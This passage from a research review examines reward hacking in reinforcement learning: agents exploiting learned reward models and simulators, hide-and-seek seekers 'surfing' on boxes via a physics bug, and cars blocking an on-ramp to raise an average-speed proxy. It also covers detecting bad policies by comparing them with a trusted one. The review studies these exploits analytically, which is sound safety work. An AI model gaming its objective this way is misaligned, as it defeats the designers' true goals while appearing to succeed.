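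The longer the first agent had trained, the better it ran and the worse the new agents did. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled first agent produces clips that show almost only good running, so the reward model learns too little about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. Here stronger search made the proxy itself worse, whereas the agents in the Atari test exploited a fixed proxy. In a small gridworld, training the first agent for longer did not noticeably hurt the new ones.

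In another gridworld, reward models gave falsely high rewards to places the first agent had rarely visited. Some new agents headed for those places and earned almost no true reward. With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first, because the models made different errors in unfamiliar places, and these partly cancelled out.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from flawed hand-written rewards and learned a correction from preferences. They then held the repaired reward constant and trained new policies for longer than they had during the repair, with three runs per environment. With the extra training, true performance stayed the same or improved in simulations of motorway traffic and pandemic policy. In a simulation of insulin dosing, it was close to the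 best possible at first but eventually deteriorated. The researchers advise training for about as many steps as the repair used, presumably because the correction covers only behaviour that appeared during the repair.

### Winning inside a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulator of a Doom scenario. In the real game, the player dodges fireballs and scores one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. They built the simulator by recording 10,000 plays with random actions and training networks to predict the next moment, including whether the player would die. They then used an evolution strategy to train a controller inside the simulator.

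In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It could also move in ways that made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller had only 1,088 parameters, far fewer than the Q\*bert networks, so finding these exploits did not require a large policy. It did have access to the simulator's internal memory, which made the simulator easier to manipulate.

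Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator more random. At each step, the simulator assigns probabilities to several possible next states and draws one. Raising a setting called temperature makes it draw unlikely states more often, whereas at a low temperature it almost always draws the likeliest. At higher temperatures, exploits that depend on steering the simulator precisely become unreliable.

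| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, slightly better than the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game than in the simulator. At 1.30, the simulator was too hard for the controller to learn well.

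The table shows the effect of changing the simulator, not of searching harder. At a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so the nearly perfect score took hardly any search. Ha and Schmidhuber published a training curve for a temperature of 1.15, but it tracks only scores inside the simulator. Taking controllers from several stages of training and testing them in the real game, as Birattari and colleagues did with their robots, would show whether longer evolution widened the gap between simulated and real scores.

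Newer systems have the same weakness. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained inside a frozen simulator of a robot arm exploited grasps that missed a cube but still attached it to the arm in the simulator. The researchers ran the planner in the actual task environment, retrained the simulator on the failures and then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one simulator and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. As with the Atari reward models, new data about the exploit fixed much of the problem.

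### Why the winner is overrated

Part of this pattern follows from statistics. Suppose ten policies are each worth 100 points, and a learned model estimates their values with random errors that follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 115, because the search tends to pick a policy with a large positive error. With 100 policies the highest estimate averages about 125, and with 1,000 about 132. Each tenfold increase in the number of policies adds less than the one before, but the overestimate keeps growing.

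In this example, choosing the overrated policy does no harm because every policy is worth 100. The true score falls only if some policies are worse and the model overrates one of them enough to make it look best. The model's errors do tend to be larger for behaviour that the training data barely covers.

Suppose the search already has a familiar policy that is worth 100 and that the model estimates exactly. It also considers unfamiliar policies that are worth 50, and the model's estimates of these have a standard deviation of 20. An unfamiliar policy looks better than the familiar one only if the model overestimates it by more than 50, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

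| Unfamiliar policies considered | Average estimate of the winner | Average true score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100.4 | 97 |
| 100 | 103.5 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 114.8 | 50 |

The proxy score rises as the true score falls, as in the three Atari games, even though nobody designed a loophole and the model is unbiased. But if the unfamiliar policies had been worth 150 on average, considering more of them would have helped.

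### Looking further ahead

Planning also chooses among candidates. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies planners that use a model estimated from limited data. Such a planner multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Its effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

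The team generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem they drew many small datasets, estimated a model from each and computed the best policy in that model for each of eleven values of γ. They then evaluated every policy in the true problem with γ set to 0.99.

With a perfect model, planning with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 would be best. With the estimated models, performance rose and then fell as the planning horizon grew. The best γ averaged between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of two or three steps, and increased with the amount of data. In a related test, lengthening the horizon kept raising the policy's value in the estimated model even after the policy's true value had begun to fall.

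Jiang and colleagues explain this by counting the policies that could be optimal, depending on what the model predicts. If the rewards are known and γ is zero, the planner takes the largest immediate reward, so normally only one policy can be optimal. At a high enough γ, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in a problem of this size could be. They proved an upper limit on the loss from model error that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of potentially optimal policies, which is similar to the slow growth in the bell-curve example. The limit also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², because errors accumulate over a longer horizon, so the number of candidates is only part of the explanation.

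This is not quite a controlled comparison of search strength, because the planner always found the exact optimum for the γ it was using. A larger γ changed what the planner maximised, not how well it searched. The result is striking because the larger γ gave worse policies despite being closer to the true objective.

In a second experiment, closer to ordinary search, the team used UCT, a planner that samples possible futures before each move, on a benchmark problem called RockSample. With a fixed number of samples, reward was highest at an intermediate depth and fell when the planner looked further ahead. The best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000. Whether deeper search helped therefore depended on the number of samples, which is another aspect of search strength.

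*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a horizon within which serious exploitation is impossible. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total error in the simulator's probabilities for what follows any action. An exploit here means two policies that the simulator and reality rank in opposite orders, each by more than one step's maximum reward. No such pair exists if the effective horizon is at most

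1 + 1/√δ

An error of 1% allows 11 steps and an error of 0.01% allows 101, so planning about ten times as far requires a simulator a hundred times more accurate. Because this is a worst-case guarantee, a planner that looks further may still find no exploit.

### Do hand-written objectives behave the same way?

A reward model or simulator fitted to limited data has small errors almost everywhere. In the find-and-keep model described earlier, these errors are exploits of different sizes, so a longer search can usually find a better one. A network's output also tends to change gradually with its input, so a policy that benefits slightly from an error can often improve step by step until it benefits a lot. By contrast, the bug that threw Sims's creatures into the air was a single fault, and a creature that almost triggered it probably gained nothing. Exploitation of ordinary bugs may therefore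 grow less steadily with training than results from learned models suggest.

However, errors in learned models are not always smooth. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examined three families of learned simulators on 26 Atari games and found that errors in predicted total reward were concentrated at the moments when the player scored or the game ended. A simulator can get nearly every frame right and still miss one of these events, and such an error is more like a programming bug than a smooth inaccuracy.

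The size of the error in a learned reward or simulator also doesn't reliably predict how much it harms performance. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), planning success rates differed by 60 percentage points between simulators whose total errors agreed to within 1%, depending on whether the errors affected parts of the problem relevant to the decision. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes gridworld reward models that differed substantially from the true reward but trained policies that did almost equally well. One of them would have failed completely in a changed environment.

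Hand-written rewards can also be wrong without any noise. The scanner in the cart example always rewards shuttling too much, by the same rule, and more data would not correct it. Once the cart has found the fastest way to shuttle, further search cannot gain any more from that flaw. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar asymmetry, in that any case of exploiting a simulator can be restated as reward hacking, but some cases of reward hacking cannot be restated as exploiting a simulator.

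Among hand-built systems, the closest match to these results is probably a physics simulator with many small inaccuracies. Birattari and colleagues' robot experiment used such a simulator, and longer evolution there also raised the simulated score and lowered the real one. The Q\*bert bug is much less similar, because an agent gains almost nothing from the bug until it triggers the blinking platforms.

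## Self-play in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the agents played about 380 million games before they learned to exploit one fault in the physics simulator. Their paper, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, reports when each new strategy appeared; such timing is rarely reported for famous exploits. But the agents trained by self-play, so their opponents kept improving too, which makes it hard to tell how much of the delay came from the difficulty of the search.

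### The game and its rewards

The arena holds one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab the nearest object, and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

Each game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to prepare. In each remaining step, the hiders earn 1 point if the seekers can see none of them and lose 1 point otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite. The reward is for the whole team and does not depend directly on boxes or ramps, so agents have a reason to use these objects only if they help with hiding or seeking.

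Another rule penalizes agents 10 points for going too far outside the play area, ten times what a hider can earn in a step. According to Packt Hub, which lists the surprises that OpenAI published, hiders without this penalty learned in rare cases to take a box and run away with it endlessly. This was an easier way to stay hidden, and Baker and colleagues add that the hiders used the boxes as shields.

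A single neural network controls the agents on both teams, but each agent acts only on its own observations. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes self-play as a natural curriculum because the opponents get steadily stronger.

### Six stages

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
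| Running and chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls to make a shelter | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the shelter | 380 million |
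| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games. The published training curves cover three runs.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the final stage. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, and the hiders had locked both ramps far from the shelter. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp. They learned to drag a box to it, climb the ramp onto the box, ride the box to the shelter and jump in.

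The ride would be impossible in reality. If you stand on a box and pull it forwards, your feet push it backwards just as hard, so you go nowhere. To move, you and the box need an outside push, normally from the ground. In OpenAI's simulator, the command to move applies a force directly to the agent, even when it is not touching the ground, with no opposing force. Grabbing a box binds the agent to it, so an agent on top of a box can carry it along.

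This fault was in the simulator from the first game. A run that stopped after 300 million games, far more than ramp defence needed, would have missed the exploit. Surfing is subtle in that it's hard to reach by chance, since a seeker must carry out several steps in the right order, but anyone who watches a video of the game can see it.

### Why surfing appeared so late

The difficulty of the manoeuvre may explain only part of the delay. In this invented example, each figure is the share of the game in which the seekers can see a hider.

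| Seekers' strategy | Hiders build a fort | Hiders also lock the ramps | Hiders also lock the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase on foot | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Move a ramp to the fort | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Surf on a box | 60% | 60% | 10% |

While the ramps are unlocked, a seeker might stumble on surfing, but training would favour using a ramp, which does the same job faster. Surfing becomes the best strategy only after the hiders lock the ramps. If the real game worked like this, the useful part of the search for surfing began at around 110 million games and lasted another 270 million.

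Seekers would probably not have learned to surf, even after 380 million games, if the hiders had never learned to lock ramps. New seekers that faced expert hiders from the start might have learned it sooner, or might have won too rarely to learn anything. Baker and colleagues don't report either experiment, so their timings don't separate the effect of more search from the effect of better opponents.

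Competition seems to have directed the search towards useful objects. Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, using a bonus for reaching rarely visited situations. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the bonus depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it depended on everything the agents could observe, presumably because there were then many easier ways to reach a new situation. The hide-and-seek agents did not need researchers to pick out the boxes, because using a box could decide whether they won.

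### The tests of batch size

Baker and colleagues varied the batch size and measured how long the agents took to reach ramp defence. Their default batch was 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive time steps, or 640,000 steps in total. With this setting, the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games and 34 hours, somewhat later than in the account of the six stages. With 32,000 chunks, they needed nearly the same number of games but more computing time. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, they did not reach ramp defence within the number of games that OpenAI allowed.

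The effect of batch size looks more like a threshold than a steady trend. Progress stalled when batches were too small, but above the threshold, larger batches saved time and had little effect on how much experience the agents needed. One likely reason is that only a very specific series of actions with a tool brings any reward. If few games in a batch contain such a series, its benefit can be hard to distinguish from random differences between games.

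The test stopped at ramp defence, so it does not measure exploits directly. It does give indirect reason to expect fewer exploits from the small batches, because seekers have little incentive to surf if hiders never learn to lock ramps. But a batch of 16,000 might have caught up with more games, and the test does not show whether a batch larger than 64,000 would have led to surfing sooner. At the default batch size and the same speed, reaching 380 million games would take about 98 hours, nearly three times as long as the test took at that setting.

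### The same search in simpler arenas

The next experiment kept the batch size constant and changed the arena.

| Hiders and seekers per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
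| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Baker and colleagues present this as evidence that variety helps agents discover tools. The walls clearly mattered most. With random walls, the agents reached all six stages even with one agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shapes in every game. Without walls, they reached four stages at most. In two of the arenas where agents reached only two stages, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields, a different strategy that apparently worked well enough.

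Removing the walls reduces variety, but it also makes shelters harder to build. A wall can form one side of a shelter, so hiders in an empty arena need more boxes and more time. If they don't build shelters, the seekers have no use for ramps, and the strategies of the later stages serve no purpose.

The movement fault was presumably present in all seven arenas, yet surfing appeared in only three. Every arena used the same batch size, so search strength in that sense can't explain the difference. But the table doesn't list training length or the number of runs for each arena, and a longer run might have added stages to the last four rows.

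The information available during training also mattered. Baker and colleagues trained a critic alongside the policy, a second network that predicts future reward and helps identify which actions were worthwhile. The standard critic received information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agent. When the researchers restricted it to what the agent could see, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps with the same computing budget.

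A hider that locks a ramp benefits only later, and the benefit depends on where the seekers and other objects are. A critic that cannot see them will probably make worse predictions, so the hider gets a less reliable training signal about whether the lock helped. The full critic strengthens the learning algorithm by supplying information rather than by trying more behaviours. The agents had the same information during play in both versions.

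Smaller design choices could also drastically increase the amount of training needed. Examples include giving each agent its own lock, instead of one shared by the team, and changing the minimum number of elongated boxes.

### An exploit or a good strategy?

Judged by the reward and the rules, surfing is a clever strategy. Seekers that surf find hiders, which is what they are rewarded for, and no rule of the game forbids standing on a box. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing but found it exciting, and the paper counts it among the six stages of growing complexity.

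The same paper lists surfing among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents exploited, and calls for ways to avoid such unwanted behaviour. OpenAI said in a tweet quoted by The Sociable that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics".

Whether surfing was an exploit depends on the true objective, as with Thompson's circuit. Surfing was legitimate if the researchers wanted only strong play in this simulator, but their stated aim was for agents to learn physical skills relevant to people. Ramp use serves that aim, since a ramp would also help a real robot over a wall. Surfing relies on a force that no real robot could produce, so it is better described as an exploit. The flaw was in the simulator, and the reward correctly recorded that the seekers had found the hiders.

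The researchers tested whether skills carried over to other tasks by further training the network from each of the six stages on five small ones. They did not measure physical realism. One task was to find a box, lock it and return to the start, and the network from the last stage did 20% better on it than the one from the first. Performance on the building tasks depended little on the stage. The ability to count hidden objects was high in the first stage and then declined. These mixed results show no general loss of useful skill when surfing appeared, though five tasks in the same simulator are a narrow test.

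### How the hiders fought back

The hiders lose points when the seekers surf, so they have a reason to prevent it. After roughly 70 to 80 million more games, they learned to lock all the boxes in place before building their shelter. Nobody had to repair the simulator or change the reward. A single-player game such as Q\*bert has no opponent who loses points when the agent exploits a bug and could learn to stop it.

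The defence only partly worked. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The movement fault also remained, so a seeker could still surf whenever it found an unlocked box.

This complicates any count of exploits, because surfing could become more common as training continues and then rarer as the hiders improve. A researcher who compared a run of 420 million games with a much longer one might conclude that stronger search reduces exploitation, while one who compared 100 million with 420 million would conclude the opposite.

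Self-play also cannot stop every exploit that hurts one side, because that side may have no counter. The seekers apparently had none when hiders ran away across open ground, so the researchers added the penalty. Packt Hub lists two more tricks but does not say when they appeared. Hiders used errors in contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

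In a variant called the food protection game, three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, who could not move for the first half of the game. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner and trap them there with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

The strategy protects the food, so whether it is an exploit is again debatable, but it depends on a rule that freezes the seekers while letting others push them. The researchers also penalized hiders for going too close to the outer walls after the preparation phase. Removing that penalty halved the experience needed to learn the trap, to 35 billion samples. Applying it throughout the game doubled the experience needed, to 140 billion samples, but did not prevent the trap. The hiders learned a more elaborate version,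 in which they stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box.

### What later versions reproduced

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) report that their agents ran, chased and built forts in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*. They reproduced the original game only loosely. Their agents could fly, so they left out the ramps and counted flying through a window as the equivalent of ramp use. They also rewarded hiders for closing doors and windows, and made the arena harder in stages. They don't report surfing, which would have little value to a flying seeker.

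Their claim to have found the strategies much faster rests partly on a mix-up of units. They compare the 2.3 million time steps their hiders needed for fort building with "25 million steps" at OpenAI, but OpenAI's figure was 25 million games, or about 6 billion steps. Even a corrected comparison would be unfair because of the extra rewards.

Kamal and colleagues found new glitches. Some seekers passed through walls at high speed, and some hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the large penalty for colliding with a seeker. Their hiders trained for roughly 20 million steps, while OpenAI's agents had played about 91 billion by the time surfing appeared. The two simulators are too different for a direct comparison, but agents in the newer one evidently needed only a tiny fraction of the training to find some physics exploits.

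*SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) followed the original much more closely. It used the same game settings, network and learning algorithm on a faster computing system, with batches up to eight times as large as the smallest that had worked for OpenAI. Its agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster. The paper describes only the first four stages and doesn't mention surfing. Its speed test measured the time to ramp defence, so it doesn't rule out surfing in longer runs.

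They also doubled the size of the arena, and with the same computing resources, the agents took almost twice as long to learn ramp defence. Doubling the resources and the batch size halved the training time again on one hardware arrangement but made almost no difference on another.

Chen and colleagues varied the algorithm in a simpler arena with one room, one box and one ramp. Their method often starts games from earlier situations in which the agents are still learning quickly. Agents trained this way reached ramp defence with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. This is good evidence that a better algorithm can speed up the sequence of strategies, but the seekers have no box to surf on when the hiders use the only one to block the room's door.

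Yi Wu, one of the original OpenAI researchers, also worked on both of these studies, so they are not fully independent confirmation. *AgentGarten* (2026) reports that agents built on a pretrained model used ramps by the tenth round of five games, but it does not report surfing. However, these agents began with knowledge that OpenAI's agents had to learn from scratch.

OpenAI released its environment code, so other researchers could test surfing more directly. They could train new seekers against a fixed set of hiders that already lock the ramps, vary the batch size or the number of games, and count how many runs end in surfing.

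## Four reinforcement learning environments with the agent's capability varied

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents of differing capability on them, and measured the true objective separately. Unlike hide-and-seek, these environments had no opponents that improved along with the search. For hand-written rewards, this study is the closest thing to a controlled comparison across several tasks.

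### Nine flawed rewards

In the traffic environment, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, where an on-ramp joins a motorway or where a road loses lanes. In the COVID environment, it tightens, relaxes or maintains social distancing rules. It sees daily test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose environment, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies.

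Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives one too little or too much weight. A proxy with an ontological error replaces the intended quantity with another meant to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right kind of thing in too small an area.

For each proxy, they varied the width and depth of the policy and critic networks. The number of parameters grew by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

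| Environment | True objective | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true objective fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Uses speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
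| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| COVID | Same | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Penalises movement too little | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No |
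| Glucose | Low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

The true objective fell in five of the nine cases. Pan and colleagues call four of these declines phase transitions, meaning that the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability and the true objective dropped sharply.

The researchers chose the flaws, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often rewards go wrong in practice. Only one of the four misweighted proxies led to a decline, compared with three of the four ontological ones. This may be because a misweighted proxy still rewards everything the designers care about, so a more capable agent can often improve on all of it at once. But with four cases of each type, the difference could easily be luck.

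### The car that would not merge

In the best-known case, the on-ramp, the designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

Stopping on the ramp can raise the average speed. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 cars are on the motorway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 32 cars slow to 20 metres per second. If they stop instead, the other 30 travel at 25 metres per second, and the average across all 32 is 23.4.

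Over a one-kilometre trip, every driver's commute takes 50 seconds if the cars on the ramp merge. Blocking the ramp cuts this to 40 seconds for the 30 cars on the motorway, but the two on the ramp never arrive. If the simulation stops after 300 seconds, the average commute is about 56 seconds, and a longer simulation raises it further. The exploit works because there are far more cars on the motorway than on the ramp.

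Pan and colleagues checked how strongly each proxy was correlated with the true objective in their agents' behaviour, both early in training and at the end. This helps show whether a proxy such as average speed is too poor for a fair test. The correlation was usually positive, even where larger networks did worse. It was negative only in the on-ramp case.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later reused this environment and found a positive correlation when they measured it on cars that imitated human drivers. The results probably differ because the two teams looked at different behaviour. Human drivers hardly ever stop for good on a ramp, so in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter commutes, and an engineer with only that data could reasonably have chosen speed as the reward.

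### Worse by whose standard?

The COVID and glucose declines are harder to call exploits. The COVID proxy did not penalize politically unpopular restrictions, but the true objective did. Agents with larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many public health officials would call that good planning, but the agents' true score fell because restrictions are unpopular when imposed before infections have clearly risen.

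In the glucose case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk more than smaller ones but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as the expected bill for a patient who cannot easily afford treatment. They priced an emergency visit for dangerously low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented would have.

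Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with the roles reversed. Their true objective was health risk, and their flawed proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. By their standard, the larger networks in the earlier experiment had improved on the true objective. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) defines two alternative true objectives for each of the traffic, COVID and glucose environments.

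None of this makes the original measurements wrong, and the glucose result still shows that optimising one goal harder can mean sacrificing more of another. But it is weak evidence that stronger agents find exploits, since the agent did what a doctor would ordinarily want. The on-ramp case doesn't have this problem, because no traffic planner would plausibly want cars to wait forever.

### The pacifist plane

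One of the Riverraid proxies rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game's own score. Agents with larger networks did better on both measures, even though the proxy looks like a bad reward for a shooting game. They steered more skilfully, shot less, survived much longer and scored points by passing checkpoints.

In terms of the cart example, the 60-parcel route was within reach here. Better steering raised both the proxy and the true score. On the ramp, raising the proxy meant leaving two cars behind. The size of the network doesn't determine which of these situations an agent is in, and designers may find it hard to tell beforehand, since a penalty for shooting sounds like a worse mistake than a reward for speed.

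The pacifist reward led to one exploit in some runs, although it is listed as a harmless proxy. Some agents found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running. A plane that never moves doesn't crash and doesn't need to shoot, so it earned a high proxy score. Pan and colleagues do not link the bug to network size, so it can't be counted for or against the trend.

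"Harmless" in the table therefore means only that the true objective did not fall as networks got larger. To test ways of detecting bad policies, the researchers also labelled individual policies as acceptable or problematic. They labelled most policies problematic under both misweighted traffic proxies, including the one under which the true objective did not fall. If small and large networks both behave badly, there is no decline to record, just as every run of the weak cart could already end in shuttling.

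### Is a larger network a stronger search?

Pan and colleagues use network size as a proxy for optimisation power, but acknowledge that larger networks do not always produce more capable agents. Increasing network size widens the set of policies that the agent can represent, much as richer edits widened the set of patches that Prophet and SPR could generate. At the same time, it can make good policies easier to find by training.

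The smaller networks could probably have represented the on-ramp exploit, since holding a car still is about as simple as driving behaviour gets. It seems more likely that their training failed to find it. Researchers could check this by training a small network to copy a large one's driving. If the copy blocked the ramp just as well, the large network's extra size must have helped with the search.

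The researchers took most training settings from each environment's original code, but they changed both the network size and the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the network. If the best learning rate differs between small and large networks, the small ones may have looked well behaved only because they were badly tuned.

To avoid relying on size alone, Pan and colleagues varied three other aspects of capability, each in a single environment.

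The test of training length used Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised movement too little. Early in training, the proxy and the true objective rose together. Further training then raised the proxy and lowered the true objective. This is the most direct test of search strength in the study, because the same agent searches for longer. What appears to be the same proxy did no harm as networks grew, so the tally would come to six of nine if it included harm from longer training. Whether a proxy looks safe can therefore depend on which aspect of capability the experimenters vary.

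To test the effect of precision in the traffic environment, the researchers kept the network size fixed and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. With finer steps, the proxy stayed about level while the true objective fell. In the COVID environment, they raised the share of the population tested at random, which gave the agent a better picture of the epidemic. The proxy showed no clear change and the true objective fell slightly.

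These two results don't fit the usual account, in which a stronger search raises the proxy score by exploiting a flaw and the true objective falls as a result. Halving the rounding step keeps every old action and adds new ones between them, yet the agent gained almost nothing on the proxy score it was maximising. One explanation is that many policies earn nearly the same proxy score, and training doesn't favour those that do better on the true objective. If so, the true objective could have risen as easily as it fell, and a single environment for each test is weak evidence that it generally falls.

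Finer control and better testing also change the task. More precise acceleration changes what the car can do, and more tests change what information the government has. Only varying training length or network size leaves the environment unchanged, as the definition of a controlled comparison used for the other cases requires.

### How sudden were the drops?

Phase transitions matter for safety because tests of smaller agents may give no warning of them. If performance on the true objective declined steadily with size, a designer could extrapolate from small agents, but when it drops suddenly, every agent below the threshold looks fine. New strategies also appeared suddenly in hide-and-seek, though there the opponents' progress helped determine when.

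The researchers don't report, in the paper or its appendix, how many times they trained each network size, so it is hard to judge how sudden the change is. Suppose the chance that a run ends with a blocked ramp rises steadily from 10% to 90% over five network sizes. With one run per size, each point on the plot shows either a merging car or a stopped one, so the plot will usually show a sudden jump, whereas twenty runs per size would show the gradual rise.

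Later experiments in these environments suggest that a few runs can mislead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their reward-repair methods with three random seeds (runs with different random starting points), then added six more to check that chance differences between seeds did not explain their comparisons. In several settings the returns fell into two separate groups or included extreme values, so they averaged only the middle five of the nine runs. Some of that variation may come from the rewards being learned.

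Laidlaw and colleagues show the shape of the drop more clearly, although they were studying a remedy. They trained agents on the flawed proxies with an added penalty for departing from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The weaker the penalty, the further the agent can depart from that policy to increase its proxy reward.

The table shows the median true score of five runs, in thousands, for one version of the penalty. Penalty strengths are multiples of the setting that worked best in each environment. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

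| Strength of penalty | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the best setting | −2.30 | −106.6 |
| Best setting | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| About half | −53.39 | −61.9 |
| About a quarter | −56.86 | −101.2 |
| One tenth | −58.85 | −181.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Base policy, for comparison | −2.28 | −72.6 |

In both environments, some freedom to pursue the proxy improved on the base policy, but too much was disastrous. Halving the penalty was enough to cause a collapse in the traffic environment, while the score in the glucose environment declined step by step. Pan and colleagues had found the same contrast when they varied network size, even though their proxy and true objectives for glucose were swapped.

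The tasks may explain this. A car on a ramp either merges or doesn't, so the agent's behaviour changes completely once stopping earns more than merging, whereas an insulin dose can change gradually. If so, a phase transition reflects the choices open to the agent more than a sudden jump in its capability.

The traffic runs at half the best penalty also varied far more than those at the best penalty, with a standard deviation of about 24,000 compared with 70. If one run in five avoided the collapse, that would produce roughly that spread. So even when a threshold is real, a single run near it could fall on either side.

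Weakening the penalty is only partly comparable to strengthening the search, because it changes what the agent maximises, whereas a longer or better search pursues the same goal more effectively. Laidlaw and colleagues also used only one network size per environment and tuned the training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking occurred without a penalty, so we can't tell from their results how often stronger agents exploit a proxy.

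Pan and colleagues proposed detecting bad policies by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step but left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. An agent that doses every five minutes for 20 days makes 5,760 decisions, so a small bias in each adds up. Anyone who checked the patient's blood sugar would notice the problem at once, but monitoring individual doses might not reveal it.

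### Later uses of the environments

Most later studies use these environments to test ways of fixing or replacing rewards and do not vary the agent's capability. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, tests a mitigation in the traffic and pandemic simulations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest to testing search strength when they trained for longer on repaired rewards and saw a decline only in the glucose simulation. Because they had already corrected the rewards, their result concerns how long a repair lasts and is not evidence for or against the original trend.

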